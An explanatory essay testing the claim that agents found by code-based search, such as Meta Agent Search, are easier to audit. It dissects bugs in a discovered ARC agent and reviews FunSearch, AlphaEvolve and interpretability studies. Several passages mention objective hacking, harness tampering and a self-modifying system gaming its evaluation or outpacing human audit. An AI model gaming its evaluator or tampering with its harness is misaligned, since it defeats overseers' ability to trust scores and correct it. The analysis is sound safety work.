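# Does searching for AI agents in program code make them easier to audit and debug?

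## What is code-based agent search, and what has been claimed for it?

An AI agent is a program that calls a large trained model, such as a language model, to carry out a task. It usually calls the model several times and often gives it tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. People wrote the first agents by hand. In code-based agent search, another program writes the agents as source code. It runs each candidate on test questions, records the score, and uses the code and scores recorded so far to write the next candidate.

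In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed code-based agent search as a promising and unexplored route within a research area they named ADAS, after the paper's title. They presented the work the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Most of their case for searching in code concerns performance, but they also argued that because people can read program code, agents found this way should be easier to interpret and debug, and therefore safer. How far that holds depends on what an agent's code contains, and a very small agent is enough to show the main parts.

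### One small agent

The large trained model inside an agent is its *foundation model*, or "model" for short. The *harness* is everything around the model, including the code and prompts that control when the agent calls the model, with what input and with which tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, opens with the line "An agent is a model plus a harness." Many researchers say "scaffold" instead of "harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the scaffold and the model's parameters. The harness can greatly affect performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap on a single benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

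Hu and colleagues print a "self-reflection" agent to show the format in which their search works. It takes about thirty lines of Python and boils down to this:

```
answer = model(task, "solve this step by step")
repeat at most 5 times:
    feedback, correct = model(task, answer, "look for errors")
    if correct is "True": stop
    answer = model(task, earlier attempts + feedback, "try again")
return answer
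```

The solver and the critic are the same model with different instructions. The *control flow* of a program is the order of steps, branches and loops set by its code, and a reader can work it out here from the code alone. The agent calls the model at least twice (one attempt, one critique) and at most eleven times (one attempt, then five rounds of critique and retry). The loop ends early only if the critic call returns the exact text "True". Otherwise, the agent returns its fifth revision, which no critic call has checked. The resulting sequence of model calls and tool calls is the agent's *workflow*. A reader can't tell from the code alone whether the critic's verdicts are any good.

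### What a search can express

Hu and colleagues treat the automated design of agents as an optimisation problem with three parts. The *search space* is the set of designs that the search is able to express. The *search algorithm* decides which design to try next. The *evaluator* is the code and data that score a candidate. For harnesses, Lee and colleagues put the goal in a formula. In simplified notation, each harness $H$ has a value

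$$V(H) = \text{average of } r \text{ over tasks and runs}$$

where $r$ is the reward for one run of the harness on one task, and the model inside the harness stays the same throughout. The search looks for the harness with the highest $V$.

The search optimises only what $r$ measures. Hu and colleagues list cost, speed and safety as things an evaluator could score, but in their own experiments they optimise only performance. Their score does not reward readability, so any readability in the resulting agents is a by-product of the search space.

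The narrowest search spaces contain only prompts. Promptbreeder, for example, evolves the wording of an agent's instructions but does not change its workflow. Such a search could reword the critic's instruction in the self-reflection agent, but it could not add a second critic or raise the limit of five rounds.

Other systems search over graphs in which each node is a model call with its prompt and each edge carries text from one call to another. GPTSwarm uses reinforcement learning to adjust the edges. Hu and colleagues object that such systems leave many components fixed, including tool use. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) add in *AFlow* that a basic graph without cycles has no natural way to express a condition, and needs elaborate extensions such as Petri nets (a formalism for modelling processes) to do so. The line "if correct is 'True': stop" is one such condition.

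Python is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation, so in theory a search over Python programs can reach any agent. Hu and colleagues also give two practical reasons for searching in code. The search can build on existing software, and models are good at writing code because they were trained on so much of it.

Their results support the claim about performance, at least in some domains. On grade-school maths problems in several languages, the agent found by their code search answered 53.4% correctly, against 30.6% for a leading prompt-only method and 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On reading comprehension, it scored 79.4 on the F1 measure, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, against 69.1 for the prompt-only method and 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On science questions and a broad multi-subject test, it led the prompt-only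 method by about two points, within the margin of error. All these agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is long outdated.

### Meta Agent Search, step by step

The algorithm behind these results is Meta Agent Search. Its central component is the *meta agent*, a program that uses a language model to write new candidate agents. In the experiments, that model was GPT-4.

Hu and colleagues give the meta agent a framework of fewer than 100 lines, not counting comments, that handles the routine work. It wraps every piece of information in a small labelled record, joins the records into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and splits the reply into named fields. The meta agent has to write only one function, named "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer. The self-reflection agent is one such function. This arrangement keeps each agent short, but the framework assembles the exact text that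 reaches the model, so anyone who wants to know that text has to read the framework too.

The search then runs as a loop around an *archive*, the store of earlier candidates and their scores.

1. **Fill the archive.** The researchers usually seed it with hand-designed agents: five for ARC, a set of grid puzzles that test abstract reasoning, and seven for the other four domains. Seeding is optional. With an empty archive the search did somewhat worse in three domains and considerably better in maths (67.5% against 53.4%).

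2. **Write an idea, then code.** The meta agent receives a description of the domain, the framework, examples of common coding mistakes and the archive so far. Its prompt asks for "interestingly new" agents that maximise the score, and encourages it to borrow from the academic literature. The reply has three fields: a "thought" that sets out the reasoning and the implementation steps, a name for the agent, and the code of the "forward" function.

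3. **Reflect twice.** In the first round the meta agent compares its proposal with the archive to judge whether it is new, looks for mistakes, and suggests improvements, including the removal of redundant code. In the second round it goes through the examples of common mistakes again and revises the code once more.

4. **Run and repair.** The new agent answers a set of validation questions: 20 puzzles for ARC, 32 questions for science and 128 for each of the other domains. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the meta agent, which diagnoses the problem and rewrites the code. This can happen up to five times.

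5. **Score and store.** The agent enters the archive with its score, and the loop starts again. It ran 25 times for ARC and 30 times for each of the other domains, at a cost of about $500 and $300 per run.

Two details of this loop matter for the safety claim. Each agent comes with a written description of what it should do, which much human-written code lacks. But the same model writes both the description and the code, and the only check that they match is that model's own review. The repair step runs only after a crash, so an agent that finishes without doing what its description says is scored like any other.

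One person could read all the code that a run leaves behind. There are 25 or 30 new programs, and even the best ARC agent is only about twice as long as the self-reflection example. Hu and colleagues report that they inspected the generated code by hand.

### What four systems let the search edit

Other groups have used the same basic loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate". The systems differ in how much of the agent the search can change, and therefore in how much an auditor has to read.

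In ADAS's Meta Agent Search, the meta agent can write any code inside the "forward" function, including prompts, roles, loops and calls to the available tools. The researchers wrote the framework, the evaluator and the meta agent, and the search does not change them.

AFlow searches by editing prompts and the code that connects model calls, using a short list of ready-made operators such as "Ensemble" and "Review and Revise". To keep the search manageable, Zhang and colleagues fix the model, its temperature (the setting for randomness) and its output format.

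**Darwin Gödel Machine.** The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has no separate meta agent. A single coding agent edits its own codebase, including its file-editing tools, and the system then tests each new version on a programming benchmark. The underlying model stays fixed, and so do the rules for keeping an archive of agents and choosing which ones to modify next. Every agent in the archive has a *lineage*, the chain of parent agents and code changes that led to it.

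*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent that does the task and the meta agent that modifies it into one editable program, so the search can also rewrite the procedure that produces later agents. The search cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of iterations, and in the main experiments it also cannot change how parent agents are selected. One stated reason for these limits is to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation.

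More such systems appeared in 2026, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a family of them. In Meta-Harness, one of the best known, a commercial coding agent writes complete harnesses, about 60 in a typical run. Before writing each one, it can read the code, scores and full execution records of every earlier candidate, whereas Meta Agent Search provided only code and scores.

An auditor of an ADAS run can concentrate on a few dozen short functions, because the rest of the code was written by people and never changes. Auditing a Hyperagents run also requires checking how the program that writes the agents has changed, and that program may differ between branches of the archive.

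### The safety claim

Hu and colleagues make the claim twice. In their argument for code as a search space, they write that code is more interpretable because it is "often readable, making debugging easier and enhancing AI safety". In their discussion of risks, they argue that publishing the work does more good than harm. They say that ADAS can make agents safer by automating the design of "explicit, interpretable workflows", and that "greater controllability and auditability" would reduce the risk of malicious behaviour.

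The two passages are about different activities. *Debugging* means looking for the cause of an observed failure in order to fix it. An *audit* checks whether an agent does, or could do, something it should not, and it may start without an observed failure. Auditing is harder because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for, or whether there is anything to find.

The claim looks strongest when code-based search is compared with methods that improve an agent by retraining its model. A harness is text, so a person can compare a new version with the previous one line by line and undo the changes. Ren and colleagues likewise describe scaffold changes as easier to reverse than changes to a model's parameters. The advantage over other search spaces is much less obvious. A search over prompts keeps a workflow that a person designed, and a graph of a few labelled model calls is fairly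 easy to understand. The freedom that makes code attractive for performance also lets the search write programs unlike any its readers have seen before, and the meta agent's prompt encourages this by emphasizing novelty.

Two later papers, also co-authored by Clune, are more guarded. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues point to the archive's "traceable lineage" as a safeguard, but warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could come to change far faster than people can audit them.

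Hu and colleagues argue for the safety claim but do not test it. Their experiments measure how well agents answer questions and how well they transfer to new domains and models. They do not measure how long a programmer takes to debug a discovered agent, or compare how many faults reviewers catch in code and in graphs. The slides for the conference talk, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* by Hu, Lu and Clune (2025), list "Safety in ADAS" under future work.

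The claim can still be tested if it is split into the five steps that lead from readable code to a safer agent. The first three steps would be enough to support the part about debugging, but the part about safety needs all five.

1. **People can read the code.** It exists as text, someone outside the search has access to it, and there is little enough of it to get through. This is the easiest step to check, and for the original ADAS agents it holds: the researchers released the code, the prompts and the agents.

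2. **Readers understand it.** They can say correctly what the program does. A test would ask programmers to explain an agent and compare their explanations with records of its runs. Names and comments help only if they are accurate, and the meta agent's labels are not always helpful. Hu and colleagues renamed one of their three best ARC agents because the generated name was confusing.

3. **Readers find faults.** Some faults are ordinary bugs or oversights, like the unchecked fifth revision in the self-reflection agent. Others are specific to automated search. *Objective hacking* raises the measured score without solving the problem that the score stands for. *Harness tampering* is a change to the harness that breaks an integrity condition, such as the honest recording of scores, whatever the intent behind it. A direct test would plant known faults in agents and count how many the reviewers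 catch.

4. **Readers can predict behaviour.** Given the code and a new task, they can say what the agent will do before it runs. For the self-reflection agent they can predict between two and eleven model calls. Predicting what the model will write in those calls is another matter, and in an agent with access to tools, what the model writes may decide what happens.

5. **The agent becomes safer.** Someone has to act on what the reading turned up, by repairing the agent, restricting it or throwing it away, and harmful behaviour then has to be rarer than in comparable agents from other methods. Meta Agent Search does none of this by itself. It keeps a faulty agent in the archive along with its score, as material for the next candidate, unless a person steps in.

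## What can a reader learn from the code of one discovered agent?

Hu and colleagues print the complete code of the best agent their search found for the ARC puzzles, which the meta agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". The code is 65 lines of Python, including comments. Using GPT-3.5, the agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent. A Python programmer can read the code in one sitting, work out how often the agent calls the model, and find several faults that the paper does not mention.

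Each ARC puzzle shows a few example pairs of grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The agent receives the grids as lists of numbers, where each number stands for a colour, and writes a Python program for the rule. The framework supplies two functions. One runs the program on the example pairs and returns feedback. The other runs it on the test grid, and the result is the agent's answer.

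### Five stages and at most 41 model calls

| Stage | What the code does | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Asks the model for a program five times, tests each one, and keeps those that solve at least one example | 5 |
| 2. "Human-like" feedback | Asks for comments on common mistakes and best practices | 1 per kept program |
| 3. Experts | Asks an "Efficiency Expert", a "Readability Expert" and a "Simplicity Expert" for comments | 3 per kept program |
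| 4. Refine | Merges the feedback and asks for a better version, three times over | 3 per kept program |
| 5. Decide | Ranks the programs by examples solved, shows the model the top three, and asks for a final program | 1 |

If $k$ of the five drafts survive stage 1, the number of model calls is

$$5 + k(1 + 3 + 3) + 1 = 6 + 7k$$

The agent makes at most 41 calls for one puzzle, when all five drafts survive. The only possible totals are 6, 13, 20, 27, 34 and 41, leaving aside automatic retries when OpenAI's servers reject a request for exceeding the rate limit. A log with 15 completed calls for one puzzle would therefore mean that a different program had run or that this one had stopped before finishing.

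The formula also shows what happens on the hardest puzzles, where no draft solves any example. Stages 2 to 4 then have nothing to work on, and stage 5 still prompts the model to reason over "all the above solutions", although there are none. The agent ends up making six separate attempts and returning the last one. This may well be common, since the agent solves only about one puzzle in seven, but the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

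A reader can also find every point where the agent runs code generated during the run. GPT-3.5 writes up to 21 programs per puzzle (five drafts, fifteen refinements and a final version), and the agent executes all of them. A reader can't tell from the agent's 65 lines what those programs will do. Hu and colleagues warn in the notes to their code repository that running it involves "executing untrusted model-generated code", and they ran all generated code in isolated containers in their own experiments.

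### Feedback that loses its word order

Before each refinement, the agent joins the test results and the reviewers' comments into one text. It then runs this line:

```
structured_feedback = ' '.join(set(combined_feedback.split()))  # Avoid redundancy
```

The "split" function cuts the text into words. A Python "set" keeps one copy of each distinct word and does not preserve their order, and "join" strings them back together in whatever order they come out. Suppose the feedback was:

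> Do not rotate the grid. Recolour the blue cells, not the red cells.

The model might then receive:

> red the cells. Recolour not Do grid. cells, blue rotate

A reader can still tell that the feedback concerned rotating and recolouring, but not whether to rotate the grid or which cells to recolour. This line of code drops repeated words, so its comment is accurate in a narrow sense, but avoiding redundancy in feedback normally means dropping repeated points.

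The fault also makes debugging harder. By default, Python changes how it orders strings in a set each time the program starts, so someone who reruns the agent to reproduce a failure may send the model a different prompt, even if every comment is the same. The fault is easy to fix by passing on the combined text as it is.

Some of the feedback is also out of date. The agent collects the reviewers' comments once, on the first draft, and reuses them in all three rounds of refinement. By the third round, the comments may describe a program the agent has already replaced.

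### Three experts without a speciality

Each reviewer in this framework has a name and a role. The name labels what the reviewer writes, and the role goes into the model's instructions, as in "You are a helpful assistant." The ARC agent creates its experts like this:

```
FM_Module(['thinking', 'feedback'], role, temperature=0.6)
```

The framework reads the second item in the brackets, such as "Efficiency Expert", as the name, so the role keeps its default value, "helpful assistant". All three experts get the same role, program and request for "targeted feedback for improvement", so they are in effect three samples from one general-purpose reviewer.

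The agent then stores each expert's comments under that expert's role. Because all three experts have the same role, each set of comments overwrites the one before. The agent therefore loses two of the three expert reviews for every program it keeps, or up to 10 of its 41 calls.

A reader could easily miss this fault, because they can see it only by reading the agent's code alongside the framework's. Comparing the code with that of the "Divide and Conquer Agent", another discovered agent in the same paper by Hu and colleagues, makes the fault easier to spot. That agent sets the role correctly by writing "role=role".

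### How a correct program can get lost

In stage 4 the agent tests each refined program and decides whether to keep it:

```
if len(correct_examples) > 0:
    sol.update(...)
```

The new version replaces the old one if it solves at least one example, however many the old one solved. The agent has no rule for stopping early, so it refines even a draft that solves all three examples. If the refined version solves only one, it overwrites the draft. The ranking in stage 5 can't recover the draft because the agent keeps no copy. Comparing how many examples each version solves before replacing the old one would fix this.

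A search can reasonably accept a worse version, since a bad program sometimes leads to a good one. But it should then store the best version so far, as people who built ARC solvers by hand have generally done. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had the model write around 8,000 programs per puzzle and selected one that was right on all the examples. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, revised programs over several generations and then chose the two best from all generations. The AI company Imbue (2026) used a similar evolutionary method and submitted the two best-scoring distinct outputs.

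The discovered agent also departs from this practice in its last step. It asks the model to write another program instead of returning the top-ranked one, and applies the new program to the test grid without first trying it on the examples. An untested program can therefore replace one that solved every example and survived all three refinements. The self-reflection agent also leaves its fifth revision unchecked, but the discovered agent has the test function available and has already used it up to 20 times on the same puzzle.

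### Is the printed code the code that ran?

One line in the listing must be wrong. It creates the model call for stage 5 from "refinement_module", an object that already exists, and passes that object a temperature setting it does not accept. Python would stop with an error at this line on every puzzle, so an agent with this line could not solve 13.7% of them.

The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. Hu and colleagues say they renamed some variables in the appendix to match the main text, and there are other traces of this. The printed framework uses both "name" and "agent_name", apparently for the same thing, and another agent calls "FM_module" where the framework defines "FM_Module", which Python treats as a different name. The odd line probably originally created a new module in the usual way. Hu and colleagues print it unchanged in the conference version.

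Renaming is much less likely to explain the other faults. It can't easily introduce a "set" or turn a comparison between two scores into a comparison with zero, so the faults that scrambled the feedback and lost programs were almost certainly in the agent that ran. The mix-up over the experts is somewhat less certain, because it depends on which attribute the code uses as a label, and renaming could change that. Readers can check all of this in the released agent files, which are also the best starting point for repairing the agent.

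### What names and comments are worth

The comments make the listing quick to navigate because each of the five stages opens with one. Some are accurate, such as the comment about keeping only solutions that passed at least one example. But a comment or name describes what the meta agent intended to build, which may differ from what it built. In this agent, the "structured feedback" is a jumble of words, the "human-like feedback" comes from GPT-3.5, and the "ensemble" is a single model call that writes a new program.

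The Divide and Conquer Agent, found for graduate-level science questions, has a more misleading comment. The comment reads "Assign each sub-problem to a specialized expert", but the code splits the model's list of sub-problems into lines and assigns them to experts in a fixed order: physics, chemistry, biology, general, then physics again. A chemistry problem at the top of the list therefore goes to the "Physics Expert". The code also treats a blank line as a sub-problem and assigns it an expert.

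Names can mislead even more, because people often see them without the code. Two of the three best agents for grade-school maths are called "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop". "Multimodal" normally means that a system handles images or sound as well as text, but these maths problems are pure text, and Hu and colleagues list support for vision as future work. The code of a related agent, the "Verified Multimodal Agent", suggests that the word refers to asking the model for a "visual representation" of the problem, such as a diagram, and passing the resulting text to the next call. An auditor who searched the archive by name for agents that process images would pick out the wrong ones.

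People also mislabel agents. The paper's appendix lists the Divide and Conquer Agent under reading comprehension, even though it names the science benchmark the agent came from. The results table gives only the researchers' new name for the ARC agent, "Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent", and omits the name the meta agent had given it.

Some names also affect what the agent does. The framework puts a title above each piece of text in a prompt, and the title includes the name of the module that wrote the text. The scrambled comments, for example, reach the model under the name "Structured Feedback". Giving such a module a clearer name would change the prompt and could change the model's answer.

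### How the faults got through

These faults probably survived because none of them makes the program crash, and the search's repair step runs only after a crash. The search therefore tends to remove only the faults that cause crashes.

Two other checks could have caught these faults. In its own review, the meta agent is first prompted to look carefully at whether the code is "actually doing what it is supposed to do", but GPT-4 missed the faults or let them stand. The researchers also did an inspection by hand, but its stated purpose was to verify "the absence of harmful behaviors". An agent that jumbles its own feedback is not harmful in that sense, so it could pass such an inspection and still need debugging.

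The paper describes the agent as it was intended to work. Hu and colleagues credit it with a "sophisticated feedback mechanism" and conclude that GPT-3.5 may be poor at evaluating and refining answers and so need complex feedback, whereas stronger models did better with a simpler agent that refines more. That may be true, but the code gives a reason to doubt it, because most of the complexity never reaches the refinement step in usable form.

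### Does each part matter to the score?

An ARC answer counts as correct if the output grid exactly matches the reference solution. Scoring ignores the program's speed and style, so it is not obvious why comments on efficiency or readability should help. There is more reason to expect comments on simplicity to help, because a simple program may be more likely to capture the real rule, while a complicated one might just memorise the positions of cells in the examples. It is also possible that the content of the comments hardly matters, and that the agent does well because it makes many attempts.

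Reading the code can show that a part of the agent has no effect because nothing uses its output. In the printed code, the comments of the efficiency and readability experts never reach another model call or the answer, so they can't affect the score.

The code can't show how much a working part contributes. The scrambled feedback does reach the model, and repairing it could raise the score by giving GPT-3.5 usable advice. The repair could also leave the score unchanged if the advice was never worth much, or lower it if the advice was often wrong and the scrambling had made it harmless. Nothing in the code makes one outcome more likely than the others, because the result depends on what GPT-3.5 writes and how it responds.

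Feedback may have helped GPT-3.5 little on the ARC puzzles even when the words were in order, though the other results are only weak evidence of this. The hand-designed Self-Refine agent, which uses feedback to improve its answer, scored 6.7%. Plain step-by-step reasoning without feedback scored 6.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Hu and colleagues traced the agent's parts through the archive of earlier agents. Several drafts with refinement and a final ensemble appeared in iteration 3, more varied feedback in iteration 5, experts on particular traits in iteration 11 and human-like feedback in iteration 12. This history shows where each part came from, but not whether the agent needs it. The search scores only whole agents, so a useless part can survive if the rest of the agent does well.

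Answering this would take an *ablation*, which means removing or changing one part of the agent, leaving everything else alone, and measuring again. The paper contains no such test of a finished agent. Its closest experiment, which starts the search from an empty archive, tests the value of the starting designs. Comparing the three best ARC agents doesn't help much, because they differ in several ways at once.

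A useful set of tests would include at least these versions:

- **The original agent, run again.** The researchers picked out the best agents by their scores on the test set. The highest of some 25 noisy scores is probably a little lucky, so comparing a changed agent with the published 13.7% would make almost any change look harmful.
- **Feedback in its original word order.** This measures the cost of the scrambling.
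- **Refinement without any feedback.** The agent would make the same number of attempts, but the model would see only the puzzle and the previous program. If the score held up, the feedback would be doing very little.
- **Experts with their proper roles,** and with all three sets of comments kept. This is the design that the paper describes.
- **Plain sampling.** The model would write 21 programs independently, and the agent would return the one that solved the most examples. One of the hand-designed agents in the comparison samples only five answers, so part of the discovered agent's lead may come from having more attempts.

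These tests would need many more answers than the original experiment collected. The researchers ran each agent five times on 60 puzzles, which gives 300 answers. If two versions each solve about 13.7% of puzzles, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.137 \times 0.863}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers from each version. This treats the answers as independent, which repeated runs on the same puzzle are not, so it is only a rough guide. With 300 answers the margin is about 5.5 percentage points, almost as large as the agent's whole lead over the best hand-designed agent (5.7 points). An ablation on that scale would probably miss the effect of any single part. Getting the margin down to two points takes about 2,300 answers per version.

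That is affordable. The original ARC run cost about $500, which covered the search and evaluating every agent it produced, or roughly 10,000 answers. At that rate, each version in the list would cost a little over $100, or perhaps a few times that because this agent makes more calls than most.

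## How much of an agent's behaviour is in its code, and how much in the model it calls?

Some automated searches use a language model to write programs that never call a model when they run. All of these programs' behaviour is in their code, so a patient reader could work out every output by hand. But much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model it calls. The claim that readable code helps people audit and debug is therefore strongest for programs that don't call a model.

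### Searched programs that call no model

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. People write most of a program, and the search rewrites one function inside it. They applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch produced a program that generates a cap set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

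Reading the code helped the researchers twice. The winning function repeatedly compared entries at mirrored positions, and the researchers used that pattern to construct the set explicitly by hand. In a related problem, the function treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers found that the resulting set stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension to 2.2202. The record before FunSearch was 2.2180, and FunSearch had reached 2.2184 before anyone noticed the symmetry.

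This is good evidence that people can learn something from searched code, because the insight led to a measurable result. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the programs interpretable compared with "a list of numbers", which is an easy standard to meet. One of their sets has more than 200,000 vectors, and the program that generates it is a few lines long. FunSearch is also more likely to build on shorter programs, whereas Meta Agent Search is not.

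FunSearch also found rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program must put each into a bin while using as few bins as possible. One of these rules gives every bin with free space $b$ a score for an item of size $s$:

$$\text{score}(b) = 1000 - b(b - s)$$

The rule then multiplies the score of the bin with the least free space by $s$ and subtracts $(b-s)^4$. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and two bins have 60 and 100 units free. The standard "best fit" rule would choose the fuller bin. FunSearch's rule scores that bin at −168,000 and the emptier one at −5,000, so it chooses the emptier one. If the fuller bin had 42 units free, its score would be 36,624 and the item would go there. The rule uses the tightest bin only when the item nearly fills it, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fit into. A reader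 with a calculator can repeat this for any item and bins, but the researchers had to add the comments in the printed code by hand.

### A readable program in production

*AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind's report on a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite whole codebases, has the clearest industrial example. The search found a seven-line function that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. If the job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

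$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and to more as they move apart. The function therefore gives higher scores to machines where the job would take equal shares of the processors and memory. This makes sense because a machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. A machine scores −2.4 if the job takes 20% of each, and −4.75 if it takes 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory.

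A reader can also find possible problems in these seven lines. The formula divides by $c$, so someone should check that no job requests zero processor capacity. The names "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual" are misleading, because a residual is normally what is left over and these are the shares that the job would use.

According to the report, the function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), partly because it performed better and partly for its "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Google DeepMind (2025) repeated these advantages when it announced AlphaEvolve, and by then the function had been in use for over a year. Neither the report nor the announcement describes a bug that someone found by reading the function,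 or compares how long it takes to fix the function and a neural network.

Some of the safety in this example comes from the scheduler, not from the function's readability. The scheduler gives the function only machines that it has already found to be available and able to run the job, so a bad score could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. The same would be true if an unreadable neural network did the scoring.

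Searching in code can also produce complicated programs. AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, the loss function and the range of settings over 15 successive mutations to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The new code adds random noise in several places, varies a clipping threshold in cycles and includes a "hallucination loss" that replaces values at random. A specialist can read each line, but would struggle to say which changes mattered. Nobody needs to know in this case, because the program outputs a list of numbers that people can round and check exactly, but most agents produce answers that are harder to check.

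### How well do people understand readable policies?

The nearest thing to a test of readability comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, but some researchers write it as a short program or a decision tree so that people can understand it. They have often claimed success without testing whether people could understand the results. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early paper in this field, said interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents human-readable programs for scheduling jobs, still leaves studies with human subjects to future work.

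Some studies involve people but measure different things. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 19 AI experts on which of four kinds of policy seemed most interpretable. The experts were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, so their answers are first impressions, and a policy that looks clear can still mislead.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a decision tree to imitate a neural network that plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, then asked 50 participants to work out which action the tree would choose in four situations. Participants could do this by comparing numbers with thresholds. One branch of the printed tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. But a second neural network computes the features from the screen, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. A participant could get all four answers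 right without learning whether the policy was chasing pellets or fleeing a ghost. The printed tree is also cut to three levels, while the performance results come from the full tree.

People may do much worse when they have to judge everything that a set of rules allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each participant saw positions in a game of capture the flag and formal rules for how a team of robots could move, then had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets did guarantee a win, so answering yes every time would have scored about 50%.

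Participants tended to approve the rules they were shown, which matters for audits. When the rules wrongly allowed plans that lost the game, participants were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as trees made no significant difference, and familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

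These percentages don't carry over to code review, because Python is not temporal logic and many programmers read it every day. But the task resembles an audit, because participants had to find out whether a short, precise text permitted a bad outcome. They did poorly even though no model was involved.

### Following the whole and understanding the parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) drew a distinction that helps make sense of these results. A system is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each of its parts, including its inputs, has a meaning a person can grasp.

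The bin-packing rule and the scheduling function are simulatable, and their parts mostly make sense. The Ms. Pac-Man tree is simulatable but not decomposable, because its inputs have no known meaning. Qian and colleagues also built trees for a spacecraft-landing game. When small, these are both simulatable and decomposable, since they test quantities such as falling speed and angle.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, followed Lipton in splitting simulatability further, into the effort of working out a single decision and the effort of reading the entire policy. A large decision tree can be easy in the first sense and hard in the second, since each decision follows only one path through it. Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies, rewrote them as plain sequences of Python operations,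 and used running time as a proxy for the first kind of effort and file size for the second. Trees ran faster than small neural networks, but the networks could have smaller files. Which kind of policy is more interpretable therefore depends on what the reader wants to do. Both proxies are measurements of computers, though, and their link to human effort is an assumption.

An agent is decomposable only down to the model call. A reader of the ARC agent from the previous section can see that one part drafts programs and another refines them. But each part consists mainly of a request to GPT-3.5, whose calculations nobody can work through by hand. The agent as a whole is therefore not simulatable, however short its code is.

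### An agent's behaviour as a probability

An agent's behaviour depends on its code $C$, the model $M$ and the environment $E$, which includes everything outside the agent that responds to it, such as files, websites and people. Let $h_t$ be the record of everything that has happened up to step $t$. The code turns $h_t$ into a prompt, the model writes a reply $y$, and the code turns the reply into an action. The probability of an action $a$ is

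$$P(a \mid h_t, C, M) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{act}_C(h_t, y) = a} M\big(y \mid \text{prompt}_C(h_t)\big)$$

In words, take every reply that the code would translate into action $a$ and add up the probabilities that the model writes them. The environment then responds with an observation $o_t$, which becomes part of the record. The probability of a whole run is the product over all steps:

$$P(\text{run} \mid C, M, E) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t, C, M) \times E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

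The code appears twice in the first formula, once in the prompt and once in the translation of replies into actions. A reader can inspect both, but the code does not contain $M$, the probability of each reply.

The self-reflection agent from the first section shows how much that can matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that its critic approves the answer with probability $q$ in each round, independently of the other rounds. With a lenient critic ($q = 0.9$), the agent makes 2.2 model calls on average and almost never reaches the fifth revision. With a strict critic ($q = 0.1$), it makes 8.8 calls on average, and in 59% of runs it returns the unchecked fifth revision. The code is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the agent will return the unchecked revision rarely or usually.

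Small differences in single decisions can also add up over a run, so someone who can predict most of an agent's steps may still be wrong about its final result. In the spacecraft game, Qian and colleagues used a decision tree to imitate one neural network. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its score. A logistic regression (a simple statistical model) agreed with the network less often, in 73.0% of situations, yet earned almost twice the network's score.

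### What a reader can settle from the code

Four kinds of statement about an agent need little or no knowledge of the model:

- **Limits on calls and steps.** If every loop has a fixed maximum, so does the number of model calls. For the ARC agent it is 41.
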